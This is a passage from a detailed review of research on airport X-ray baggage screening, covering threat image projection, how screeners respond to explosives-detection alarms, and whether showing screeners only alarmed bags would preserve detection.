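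These displays all show what is in the bag, but threat image projection (TIP) adds a weapon or bomb from a stored X-ray image. The screener judges the combined image as usual, and the system then records the screener's answer and shows whether it had inserted anything. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a University of Basel thesis, describes TIP as the usual way for airports to measure screeners' performance. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and these screeners must pass a test before they return to screening.

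To insert an object, the program chooses a stored image and a position, then merges the image with that of the bag. The merged colour and brightness have to reflect both the object and whatever overlaps it. Under the exponential law, the fractions of the beam that get through multiply. If the bag lets half the beam through and the inserted knife a quarter, the merged pixel should correspond to an eighth. The program also has to apply the same processing, such as edge enhancement, to both images. Some systems avoid merging by showing a prepared image of a whole bag, but this works only where the screener can't see the real bag.

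TIP images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional cabin-baggage screeners to rate 600 TIP images from 14 single-view scanners at one European airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. After a correction for the deliberately large share of missed images in the sample, 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the object seemed to pass through another item or lay at an odd angle. Others were technically sound but showed a scene that made no sense, such as a gun in plain view on a small purse.

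Screeners rated 65% of the TIP images showing trays of loose belongings as unrealistic, but only 8% of those showing a bag. They very rarely complained about colour, size or sharpness. The lack of complaints about colour may not mean that the colours were realistic, because screeners seldom see a real bomb and may not know what one should look like.

The average TIP hit rate at this airport was 88%. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how often screeners would find real threats, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. They still consider TIP useful for comparing screeners, since people who do well at it also do well in certification tests. But a TIP hit rate leaves out false alarms, so an airport also needs the rejection rate on ordinary bags.

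Alarm-only viewing changes what TIP can measure. Suppose the system inserts objects only into images that the software has already sent to a screener. TIP then measures the screener's part, while the hit rate of the whole process is

H_total = H_software × H_screener

If the software's hit rate is 90% and the screener's is 88%, the combined hit rate is 79%. If the software's hit rate fell to 60%, the combined rate would drop to 53%, but the TIP score would still be 88%. Inserting the artificial object into the scan data before the software analyses it could test both the software and the screener, provided that the object is realistic enough for both. Otherwise, a poor score might only mean that the software missed a bad imitation.

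Filtering would also reduce the number of test images each screener sees. At airports that use TIP, about 2% of images contain a threat, according to Hättenschwiler and colleagues. At that rate, a screener who views 1,000 bags gets 20 test images. If the screener sees only the 5% of bags on which the software raises an alarm, that falls to one test in 50 images. An 88% hit rate measured on 100 tests is accurate to within about six percentage points, but collecting 100 tests would take 100,000 bags with the filter, compared with 5,000 without it. Inserting objects into 20 of the 50 images would restore the number of tests, but 40% of the images would then contain a threat. People tend to miss more threats when threats are rare, and these scores would come from a job in which they are common.

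### From one display to another

TIP scores and certification tests measure performance on a particular display. According to CASRA, which builds simulators of several manufacturers' CT scanners, models differ in the colours and opacity they give materials, the colours that mark an alarm, and the tools for slicing, isolating a region and adjusting contrast.

No published experiment appears to train screeners on one manufacturer's display and test them on another's. The closest evidence concerns the move from flat images to CT. Half the screeners in Hättenschwiler and colleagues' experiment had worked only with flat images, and the researchers concluded that such screeners need no extensive special training to reach a comparable level with CT. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) came to the same conclusion in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*. The screeners in Latscha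 and colleagues' experiment had not worked with CT in hold baggage either, but after a short introduction they did better with it than their colleagues did with flat images.

So much of the skill seems to carry over, probably the knowledge of what a bomb's parts look like and how they connect. In the 2019 study, screeners with CT experience did better on both displays. This doesn't prove that CT work improves the reading of flat images, because they weren't assigned to CT at random. They were also about eight years younger on average, and Bolfing and colleagues had found that older screeners did somewhat worse with the same amount of training.

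Other results give reason to expect some loss. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment in which practice made people much better at identifying threats, but part of the gain applied only to the images they had practised with. Michel and colleagues' screeners did worse as soon as the colours or brightness changed, even with the same scanner and bags. Unfamiliarity may explain part of that drop, and worse images the rest.

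An experiment could separate the effect of familiarity from how easy each display is to read by training one group on each manufacturer's display and then testing both groups on both. Familiarity would matter if each group did best on the display it trained on, while better scores from both groups on the same display would mean that display is easier to read. For now, an airport that changes suppliers has good reason to test its screeners on the new display before relying on their old scores.

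## Experiments on alarms and marks in the image

A red frame on the display alerts the screener to a possible threat in the bag. How much it helps depends on how the screener responds, which psychologists describe with two measures. Compliance is the tendency to act on an alarm, which researchers usually calculate as the share of bags with an alarm that the screener rejects. Reliance is the tendency to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety, calculated as the share of bags without an alarm that the screener clears.

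After many false alarms, people start to dismiss true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. They may also clear a dangerous bag because the software left it unmarked. This is called an omission error, and it is a form of automation bias, which means using the software's verdict instead of examining the image. A related term, complacency, means checking too little because the software is usually right.

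The rarity of prohibited items at checkpoints encourages both errors. In the earlier example of a million bags, nearly every alarm was false and nearly every unmarked bag was harmless. A screener who cleared every bag would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every prohibited item.

### Three alarm settings

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on a simulated checkpoint. (The first author's name also appears as Huegli.) The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, which lack a bomb's other components. The simulated software marked only explosives. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), in which Huegli describes the experiment, gives the three settings:

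| Setting | Software's hit rate | Software's false alarm rate | PPV | Screeners' compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| State of the art | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Low false alarm rate | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

The risk-based setting imitates an airport that switches the software on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk.

The design separates the software's sensitivity (d′) from the share of its alarms that are true (PPV). The first two settings have almost the same d′, about 1.9, and differ mainly in the alarm threshold. The risk-based setting has a much lower d′, about 0.8, but the same PPV as the state-of-the-art one. Screeners complied with alarms more when the PPV was higher, but detection was better overall with the two more sensitive settings.

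The benefit also depended on the item. Screeners rejected 79% to 88% of the bags with complete bombs, even when the software marked only 21% of them. They were less confident about bare explosives, which often look like a harmless organic mass, and the two more sensitive settings helped a lot with these.

At the false alarm rate of 20%, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Out of 100 bags containing bare explosives, the software would mark 86 and screeners would act on about 43 of them. So the software was most useful for the items that screeners found hardest to recognise, but that difficulty also made it hard for them to tell which alarms were true. According to CASRA, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) had already found a similar effect with single-view scanners in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*.

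Compliance measures how many alarms screeners acted on, not whether those alarms were true. The near match in the table between their compliance of 28% and the software's PPV of 0.3 therefore doesn't show that they judged the software about right. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true. A screener who rejects 28 of the marked bags at random catches about eight of the 30 threats. Another who rejects 28 bags that all contain threats has the same compliance but catches 28. The screeners in the experiment were between these two cases, because they acted on true alarms more often than on false ones.

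Their scepticism did help screeners clear most of the false alarms, so they rejected about as many harmless bags with the 20% setting as with the 5% settings, and only slightly more than without software.

### Frames in the wrong place

A false alarm usually only wastes time, but it can cause a miss if the bag contains a weapon elsewhere and the frame draws the screener's attention away from it. Researchers call such a frame a miscue.

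In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 bags. Of these bags, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated explosives-detection software correctly marked 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms.

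The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups that differed only in where these 32 alarms appeared. The false-alarm group saw all 32 on harmless bags. The miscue group saw all 32 on bags with a gun or knife, but in the wrong place. The mixed group saw 16 of each kind.

Both groups that saw miscues detected knives less well than the false-alarm group, and detection rates differed by about eight percentage points across the groups. The effect was weaker for guns, which are easier to recognise, and only the mixed group did significantly worse with them. All three groups found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. Response times did not differ significantly, so the miscue groups hadn't simply worked faster. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may cause screeners to stop searching too early.

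The mixed group saw half as many miscues as the miscue group but did no better. One reason may be that every wrong alarm in the miscue group meant the bag contained a weapon elsewhere. A screener who noticed this could take a wrong alarm as a reason to keep looking. Airport screeners have no such clue, so the mixed group's result is probably more realistic.

Half of the knives in the miscue group and a quarter of those in the mixed group were in bags with a misplaced frame. If these bags account for the entire eight-point gap, the hit rate in those bags fell by 16 points in the miscue group and 32 in the mixed group. At a checkpoint, software with a 7% false alarm rate would put a misplaced frame on only about seven of every 100 bags with a knife, which would lower the overall hit rate for knives by about one or two points. The loss could be larger, because Huegli and colleagues expect miscues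 to have a stronger effect at work, where weapons are much rarer.

### Electronic devices left in bags

With explosives detection software, some airports can let passengers leave laptops and other devices in their bags. This shortens the queue but makes the images harder to read. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested 100 professional screeners but excluded two because of a mix-up with participant numbers. One group viewed devices in separate trays without the software, a second viewed them in trays with it, and a third viewed them inside bags with it.

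Each screener judged 384 images, 48 of which showed a device containing a prohibited item. Sixteen of these items were bombs. The software marked 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms, so about one alarm in four was correct.

The software improved bomb detection when the devices were in trays, but screeners using it also rejected nearly twice as many harmless images as the group without it. The paper reports no sensitivity measure that combines these two results, so part of the improvement may have come from screeners being more willing to reject images.

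Screeners ignored 42% of the true alarms when the devices were in trays and 54% when they were in bags. They also cleared 60% and 82%, respectively, of the images with an unmarked bomb. Applied to 1,000 bombs, these rates give the following result:

| What happens to the bomb | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software marks it, screener rejects | 435 | 345 |
| Software marks it, screener clears | 315 | 405 |
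| Software leaves it unmarked, screener rejects | 100 | 45 |
| Software leaves it unmarked, screener clears | 150 | 205 |

Together, screeners and software would find 535 of the 1,000 bombs with devices in trays and 390 with devices in bags. The software alone would mark 750. If screeners had rejected every marked image and judged the unmarked ones as before, they would have found 850 with devices in trays and 795 with devices in bags. Ignored alarms therefore led to more missed bombs than omission errors did in both groups.

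Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses on unmarked bombs to over-reliance on the software. This may be right, but the experiment had no group that viewed devices inside bags without software. Such a group might have missed many of the same bombs because they were hard to see. The figures are also based on only four unmarked bombs per screener.

The evidence on complacency is also mixed. Huegli and colleagues argue against it because screeners dismissed 87% of the false alarms with devices in trays and 92% with devices in bags. These figures show that screeners did not accept alarms blindly, but they are weak evidence of how carefully screeners searched unmarked images, where complacency would be more dangerous. Screeners rejected a larger share of the unmarked images with bombs than of the harmless ones, so they can't have stopped looking altogether.

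The software did not impair the detection of guns and knives in this experiment, unlike in the miscue experiment. The two results are compatible because no image with a gun or knife had a red frame here.

### Screeners and beginners

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students after excluding one student for poor performance. Half of each group used software that they could set to give no help, frame the whole bag, or frame the suspected object. Half of the 265 greyscale images contained a gun or a knife.

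The software raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49 but barely changed the screeners', which was 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. With only 15 people in each of the four conditions, this contrast between screeners and students narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Chavaillaz and colleagues note that the task was easy for professionals, who might have benefited from the software if the targets had been explosives. The 2020 experiment supports this, since professionals gained a lot there with bare explosives.

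The screeners followed the software more often than the students did. Their compliance was 76%, compared with 58% for students, and their reliance was 96%, compared with 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts use the software to confirm their own decisions, while beginners use it as a guide.

A simpler explanation is that these measures partly reflect skill. Most marked bags contained a weapon, so a screener who ignored the software and found most of the weapons unaided would still have shown high compliance. The software also never missed a weapon in this experiment, so clearing an unmarked bag was always correct. The screeners' high reliance therefore isn't evidence that they would commit more omission errors.

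An airport that wants to know how its screeners use alarms has to record what they do, because their ratings of trust in the software are not a reliable guide. In this experiment, trust ratings correlated with compliance among students but not among screeners. They didn't correlate with reliance in either group. In the electronics experiment, they didn't correlate with compliance or reliance.

### How well people combine two judgements

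A person and a fairly good aid should do better together than either does alone, if they make different mistakes. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) examined how close people come to this. Participants searched coloured X-ray images for a knife, both unaided and with an aid that was right 93% of the time and displayed its result as text. The researchers compared the participants' performance with several statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions.

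Across three experiments, the participants came closest to the least efficient model, in which a person defers to the aid with a probability of 50%. The experiments varied when the aid's result appeared, how certain people were about the target, and how common knives were.

A calculation shows how much such a strategy can hurt performance. Suppose that half the bags contain a knife, that a person judges about 84% of all bags correctly (a d′ of 2), and that the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's.

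- Deferring to the aid half the time gives (84% + 93%) / 2, or about 89% correct.
- Always deferring gives 93%.
- Weighing the two judgements correctly gives about 95%.

To weigh the aid's verdict correctly against their own view of the image, the person has to treat the verdict as evidence of a known strength. When the aid reports a knife, the odds that there is one are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. The person should overrule the aid only if the image favours a harmless bag by more than 13 to 1. Ideal weighing is just two points better than always deferring to the aid, so with an aid this good, a person's judgement can improve the result only slightly and could worsen it by more.

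*Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports the same pattern in an experiment where 120 psychology students looked for guns and knives. Students who worked with software that had a d′ of 1.27 reached a d′ of 2.23, while those whose software had a d′ of 2.75 reached only 2.48. The better software improved students' performance, but they would have done better still by copying its answers.

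That experiment also varied what the false alarms looked like. For some students, the software wrongly marked objects shaped like a weapon, and for others it marked objects that looked little like one. The number of false alarms was the same, but d′ was 2.14 with the weapon-like objects and 2.57 with the others. Better software may therefore raise fewer false alarms but leave screeners with the ones that are hardest to dismiss.

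### Graded alarms

If people struggle to judge how far to trust an alarm, the software could show how certain each alarm is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this at a simulated subway checkpoint. A two-level alarm showed either "Danger" or "Safe", while a graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. In another condition, the software hid the bags it classified as safe, but Zhou did not include this condition when comparing detection. Students worked with software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and 30% of the images contained a prohibited item.

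With two-level alarms, the students' d′ exceeded that of the software alone by about 70%, 41% and 11% as the software became more reliable. In the table, those percentages are converted to d′ values:

| Software's reliability | Software alone | Students with two-level alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 |

With graded alarms, d′ peaked at 80% reliability. At 90% it fell to 1.87, well below that of the software alone, and the difference from two-level alarms was significant (p = 0.003). At 70% and 80%, the two formats did not differ significantly. The detection results therefore don't support the part of Zhou's advice that recommends graded alarms for less reliable software.

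Zhou attributes the drop to confusion caused by the extra messages when the software was almost always right. However, only 16 of every 100 images at that level had one of the two middle messages. A fall in d′ from 2.8 to 1.87 corresponds to roughly ten more errors per 100 images, if the students favoured neither "harmful" nor "harmless". To explain the drop, confusion over the middle messages alone would have to cause extra errors on most of those 16 images.

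A more likely reason for caution is that only six students worked at each level of reliability, so one or two poor performers could have shifted the average considerably. The paper also reports recruiting 21 students and excluding one, yet it analyses 18. That student was excluded because his accuracy was below the software's, which makes it harder to find out how often people do worse than their aid. The result is a good reason to test graded alarms before buying them, but it is too weak to rule them out.

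### From the laboratory to the checkpoint

Threats are far more common in all these experiments than at an airport. CASRA estimates that real or simulated explosives appear in 1–2% of the images a screener sees, and nearly all of these come from threat image projection (TIP) and covert tests. The next table compares the share of alarms that are true. The figures for the experiments follow from their set-ups, and the last row applies the state-of-the-art setting from the 2020 experiment to CASRA's estimate.

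| Setting | Participants | Images with an item the software should mark | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hügli and colleagues, three settings | Screeners | 8–9% | 30–50% |
| Huegli and colleagues, electronics | Screeners | 4% | 26% |
| Huegli and colleagues, miscues | Screeners | 12% | 60% |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues, weapon-like objects | Students | 50% | 72–91% |
| Zhou, two-level alarms | Students | 30% | 50–79% |
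| Airport checkpoint | Screeners | 1–2% | 4–8% |

Screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult items when 30% of alarms were true. Almost every alarm at a checkpoint is false, so the cry-wolf effect should be worse there if compliance keeps falling with the PPV. Unmarked bags are also even more likely to be harmless at a checkpoint than in the laboratory, which encourages omission errors. The knife-search experiments are some evidence against a large effect, since Boskemper and colleagues found similar performance when they varied prevalence. But no laboratory session reproduces months of work under checkpoint conditions.

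Newer equipment should raise the share of alarms that are true, but most would still be false. Huegli and colleagues expect explosives detection software on CT scanners to reach false alarm rates below 5%. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, between 14% and 25% of alarms would be true at CASRA's estimate of prevalence. The top of that range is about the same as the share in the electronics experiment, where screeners ignored around half of the true alarms.

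The experiments with professionals are a better guide to airports, because students lack the training to recognise a bomb and have to work with familiar shapes such as guns and knives. But all the experiments with professionals come from researchers connected with CASRA or its chairman. Zhou and Boskemper and colleagues work outside that group, and their results also suggest that people often make poor use of good advice.

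Another limit is that the three larger experiments with professionals all tested alarms for explosives, while the alarms that EU rules leave for screeners to resolve on the display come mainly from prohibited-items software (APID). Screeners recognise guns far more easily than bare explosives, so they may ignore fewer true APID alarms than true explosives alarms. The only professionals tested with APID alarms were the 15 in the 2019 comparison, three of whom chose to work without the software's help.

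### What reduced the errors

In the 2022 experiment, screeners in the group with electronic devices taken out of bags ignored fewer true alarms and overlooked fewer unmarked bombs than the group with devices left in, but they also rejected about twice as many harmless images. Taking devices out also gives up much of the time airports hoped to save with the software.

Raising the alarm threshold increased compliance from 28% to 48% in the 2020 experiment, but lowered the software's hit rate from 86% to 60%. If an airport raised the threshold, screeners would ignore a smaller share of alarms, but the software would miss more prohibited items.

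Explaining the software to the people using it did little to prevent errors. Before both later experiments by Huegli and colleagues, screeners learned the software's hit and false alarm rates and practised with feedback, but still made the errors described above. In the experiment with weapon-like objects, half the students read an explanation of why the software might mistake a harmless object for a weapon. Their detection did not improve, and they took 1.59 seconds instead of 1.37 to report a weapon. Chavaillaz and colleagues think that longer, interactive training might work better.

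In all three papers, Huegli and colleagues recommend a stricter rule under which screeners must send every bag with an explosives alarm to a further check, or the system does so automatically. CASRA advises this in particular when the PPV is below 0.5. At a prevalence of 2%, software with a 90% hit rate exceeds that value only if its false alarm rate is below 1.8%, so the advice covers practically all the equipment discussed here.

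None of the experiments gave a group of screeners this instruction, so the case for it rests on arithmetic like that in the electronics example. The arithmetic is persuasive if screeners follow the rule and the further check finds the explosive. Cost is the main obstacle. CASRA considers it feasible to check 5% of bags without additional staff but calls 20% impractical. The rule also doesn't cover unmarked bags, so screeners still have to search every image for guns, knives and the bombs that the software misses.

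## Showing screeners only the bags that trigger an alarm

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a further check, while screeners still search the images of the other bags. Under alarm-only viewing, screeners see only the images with an alarm.

Showing screeners only the bags that trigger an alarm saves a great deal of work. In theory it could also improve detection, because people are less likely to miss a threat when threats appear more often. But every threat that the software fails to flag is missed, so screeners would have to judge the remaining images better to keep the total number of threats detected the same.

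### The break-even point

Let m be the software's hit rate. When screeners see every image, they reject a share h_f of the threats that the software flagged and a share h_u of those it left unflagged. Together, software and screeners find

full viewing = m · h_f + (1 − m) · h_u

When screeners see only the images with an alarm, the second term disappears. Their hit rate on flagged threats may also change, so it needs its own symbol, h_w:

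alarm-only viewing = m · h_w

Alarm-only viewing therefore finds more threats only if

h_w − h_f > h_u · (1 − m) / m

The left side is the screeners' improvement in detecting flagged threats, and the right side is the number of threats they would have found in the unflagged bags divided by the number of flagged threats.

Suppose a million bags pass through a checkpoint and 100 of them contain a threat. The software flags 90% of the threats and 10% of the harmless bags. Screeners who see every bag find 81 of the 90 flagged threats (90%) and 5 of the 10 unflagged ones (50%), or 86 in total.

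Alarm-only viewing cuts the number of images screeners see from a million to about 100,000, but 10 threats pass without anyone seeing them. To find 86 of the 90 flagged threats, screeners would need a hit rate of about 95.6%, which means missing four instead of nine.

The required improvement depends heavily on the software. The next table keeps the same two screener hit rates and varies only m:

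| Software's hit rate | Threats found with full viewing, per 100 | Screener hit rate that alarm-only viewing needs |
|---|---:|---:|
| 75% | 80 | Impossible |
| 80% | 82 | Impossible |
| 90% | 86 | 95.6% |
| 95% | 88 | 92.6% |
| 99% | 89.6 | 90.5% |

Even a perfect screener could not make up the loss if the software's hit rate were below about 83%. Huegli and colleagues give hit rates of 75–90% for the multi-view explosives detectors that let European airports leave electronics in bags, so with these screener figures, some of that equipment would fall below the threshold.

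A single value of m can also mislead, because software detects some items much better than others. If it flags 98% of guns and 70% of small knives, an airport could detect more threats overall while missing more small knives. For a kind of object the software was never trained to detect, m is close to the false alarm rate, since a bag containing one reaches a screener only if something else in it sets off an alarm.

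The electronics experiment described earlier measured the values needed for the formula. Its software flagged 75% of the bombs. With devices in trays, screeners rejected 58% of the flagged bombs and 40% of the unflagged ones, so they would need to reject 71% of flagged bombs for alarm-only viewing to break even. With devices left in bags, they rejected 46% and 18%, so the break-even rate is 52%, only six percentage points above their actual rate for flagged bombs.

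So the less screeners find in unflagged images, the less an airport loses by hiding those images. But this argument for the filter depends on screeners performing poorly, and they may have missed those bombs partly because they trusted the software. In that case, an airport could try to raise h_u instead of hiding the images.

### Why people miss rare threats

The main reason to expect h_w to exceed h_f is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a paper on mammography, cites an experiment with an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. People searching for a letter T among Ls show a similar effect, as do trained radiologists and airport security officers.

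Older research on vigilance had already found that people overlook rare signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments were brief, so people could miss one through a moment's inattention. An X-ray image stays on the display until the viewer moves on. Rarity must therefore affect how people search or decide, as well as whether they are paying attention at a given moment.

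People who answer "harmless" hundreds of times in a row may start to do so by habit, before they have finished looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation of misses in some circumstances. If it applied in every case, people could correct most of their misses simply by taking back their answers. A checkpoint could allow this with a button that recalls the last bag.

The eye-movement research that Donnelly and colleagues review suggests that a recall button would not be enough. As targets become rarer, people look directly at fewer objects in each image, and they can't correct a mistake about an object they never looked at. They also become less willing to report a target, so their hit rate and false alarm rate both fall.

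If the rarity of threats mainly makes people reluctant to say "harmful", a filter that makes threats more common among the bags screeners see would raise both the hit rate and the number of needless searches.

### An hour of screening at two levels of prevalence

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested this with 71 professional screeners. Each screener completed two one-hour tests, three to five weeks apart, according to Buser's thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. A gun, knife or bomb appeared in half the images in one test and in one in eight in the other. Some screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the others worked straight through. EU rules on X-ray screening require these breaks unless screeners change to another task.

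Fast screeners would normally be judged on more images than slow ones. To avoid this, the researchers divided the test into 12 five-minute blocks and scored only the first 24 images of each block, which everyone had time to finish.

Both the hit rate and the false alarm rate were higher when half the images contained a threat. On the usual sensitivity measure, d′, screeners appeared to perform better when threats were rarer. The researchers considered this implausible because those screeners also worked faster. They instead used d_a, with a slope of 0.65 estimated from the experiment, and concluded that prevalence had changed how readily screeners rejected a bag. They found no sign that it had changed screeners' ability to recognise a threat.

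The change took time. Although the researchers had told the screeners how common threats would be, it was only in the second 20 minutes that false alarms rose in the high-prevalence test and fell in the low-prevalence test. After that, the screeners' readiness to reject stayed stable. Screeners who move to alarm-only viewing would presumably adjust in the same way, by experiencing the new mix of images.

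In this experiment, detection did not decline over the hour and breaks did not affect it, although screeners without breaks reported more distress. An airport therefore can't count on the filter to improve detection by preventing a large decline within each session.

### How much the filter changes prevalence

In the example of a million bags, one image in 10,000 contains a threat when screeners see every bag. When they see only the bags that trigger an alarm, 90 in about 100,000 images contain one. Prevalence rises about ninefold, roughly the software's hit rate divided by its false alarm rate.

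At a prevalence of 0.09%, a screener would still see a real threat only about once in 1,100 images, far less often than in any of the experiments above. The low-prevalence effect becomes stronger as prevalence falls, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which used 10% as its "low" condition. But it is hard to say what a rise from 0.01% to 0.09% would do. It might help, or screeners might feel at both levels that threats never appear.

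Threat image projection (TIP) makes the change even smaller. At an insertion rate of 2%, inserted threats outnumber real ones by 200 to 1 when screeners see every bag and by 22 to 1 when they see only the bags that trigger an alarm. The share of images with a real or inserted threat rises from about 2.01% to 2.09%, which is too small a change for any screener to notice.

Airports can show screeners more threats by inserting more threat images, with or without a filter. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe this as one purpose of TIP, along with giving screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. The benefit may be limited, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that in mammography, adding images with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

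The filter should have more effect on items that passengers often forget to take out. If 1% of bags contain a pocket knife, the same software would raise the prevalence of knives among the viewed images to about 8%, close to the lower level in the one-hour experiment. Any benefit from higher prevalence would therefore be greater for forgotten pocket knives than for bombs.

### More time for each image

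Screeners might also do better because they are less rushed. If an airport kept the same staff and filtered out 90% of the images, screeners would have ten times as long for each remaining image.

Buser's thesis describes two studies of workload at airports. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed TIP records from sessions of up to 30 minutes and found that the hit rate fell by two percentage points over a session, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month field study in which 22 screeners worked in a remote room for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. The hit rate again fell with time only when the workload was high.

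Screeners in the longer sessions could stop early if they felt tired, so the results for the later minutes come disproportionately from people who still felt fresh. The decline might be larger for screeners who had to continue. Even so, the two-point loss that Meuter and Lacherez measured is less than half of the 5.6-point improvement required in the example.

The airport may not keep the same number of screeners, because labour is one of the main potential savings. If the number of screeners falls in proportion to the number of images, they get no extra time for each image. Each image would also take longer on average, because every one would have an alarm to resolve.

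Spare time might be more useful if screeners followed a fixed procedure for resolving alarms. In a conference paper on hold baggage, Hättenschwiler and colleagues concluded that such a protocol could further improve detection with CT images. That improvement would raise h_w, but it would also raise h_f if an airport used the same protocol for alarms under full viewing.

### Trading searches for detection

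The break-even formula counts the threats that screeners find but not the harmless bags they reject. It therefore understates the advantage of alarm-only viewing, because screeners can't wrongly reject bags whose images they never see.

Suppose that, under full viewing, screeners reject 10% of the harmless bags with an alarm and 2% of those without one. In the example, that means about 10,000 needless searches of flagged bags and 18,000 of unflagged ones. Alarm-only viewing eliminates the 18,000 searches of unflagged bags. The airport could then do fewer searches overall, or it could search more of the flagged bags instead by telling screeners to reject them more readily.

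If d_a stays constant at a slope of 0.6, raising the screeners' hit rate from 90% to 95.6% would raise their false alarm rate on flagged bags from 10% to about 28%. That would mean 28,000 needless searches, the same number as under full viewing. Alarm-only viewing would then find 86 threats, as many as full viewing, and screeners would look at only a tenth of the images, without any improvement in their skill.

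The tie results from the numbers chosen. If screeners had rejected only 1% of the unflagged harmless bags, alarm-only viewing would save fewer searches and would need more of them for the same detection. *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (Sterchi, 2019) reports that screeners can change how readily they reject bags and thereby detect more threats of an unfamiliar kind. But they would probably need an instruction to do so, since the change in prevalence alone may be too small to prompt it.

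This is the most promising argument for the filter, but the ten threats that the software missed still go through to the aircraft. Screeners would have caught five of those, and the airport now catches five others instead. If the software's misses are mostly of one kind, the airport has stopped looking for that kind altogether.

### What "automated decision" meant in 2018

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, published in 2018, reports two experiments that tested screeners from two international airports in three conditions: without explosives detection software, with alarms that screeners resolved on the display, and with an "automated decision by the machine". The automated decision gave the best detection but a slightly higher false alarm rate.

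The phrase describes automatic referral, although it sounds as if screeners saw only the bags with an alarm. Sterchi, who co-wrote the paper, explains in his thesis that the detection of bare explosives improved only when screeners "could not decide against an alarm". Huegli and colleagues' later paper likewise defines an automated decision as sending bags with an alarm directly to a secondary search. Neither description suggests that bags without an alarm were hidden from screeners.

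The experiments are therefore evidence against letting screeners overrule explosives alarms. This evidence is useful because the later papers recommended automatic referral without testing it. Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without software, which improved their detection only of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved substantially at detecting both. Screeners at the two airports differed in their familiarity with such software as well as in experience, so familiarity may explain part of the contrast.

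Under automatic referral, the combined hit rate is m · c + (1 − m) · h_u, where c is the share of threats that the further check finds. The next table applies this to the example, on the generous assumption that the further check finds everything:

| Procedure | Threats found | Images a person judges | Bags sent to a further check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full viewing, screeners resolve alarms | 86 | 1,000,000 | 28,000 |
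| Alarm-only viewing, screeners judge as before | 81 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Alarm-only viewing, screeners reject more readily | 86 | 100,000 | 28,000 |
| Automatic referral, screeners judge the rest | 95 | 900,000 | 118,000 |

Automatic referral finds the most threats here and alarm-only viewing saves the most work, so proof that one improves detection is only weak evidence about the other. Further checks quadruple under automatic referral, whereas the 2018 paper describes the rise in false alarms as slight and acceptable in operation. The size of the rise depends on the software's false alarm rate and on how many false alarms screeners would have dismissed.

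Those extra checks also slow the queue. CASRA (2018) describes a computer simulation of 38,400 hours of screening that varied the false alarm rates, the groups of screeners and the length of the extra check. According to Sterchi, throughput fell as the software's false alarm rate rose, while quick checks and screeners who raised few false alarms themselves increased it.

### The missing comparison

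No published experiment appears to compare detection under true alarm-only viewing with detection under full viewing of the same bags. Zhou's subway experiment measured only trust when the software hid images. CASRA's website lists several experiments on automated threat detection, but none of their titles mentions alarm-only viewing.

Hold-baggage research comes closest to testing whether screeners judge suspicious bags better when the other bags are removed, since hold-baggage screeners normally see only images that triggered an alarm. But neither Hättenschwiler and colleagues nor Latscha and colleagues included a group that also searched the bags without an alarm, so their experiments show only how well screeners judge suspicious bags on a particular display.

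CASRA (2025) has since used eye tracking to study software that marks guns and knives. The experiment tested how much a correct mark improves detection, whether detection suffers when the software misses a threat, and whether screeners concentrate less when they have the software. Those questions concern h_f and h_u for prohibited-items software (APID), which are on the full-viewing side of the formula. Answering them would still leave h_w unknown.

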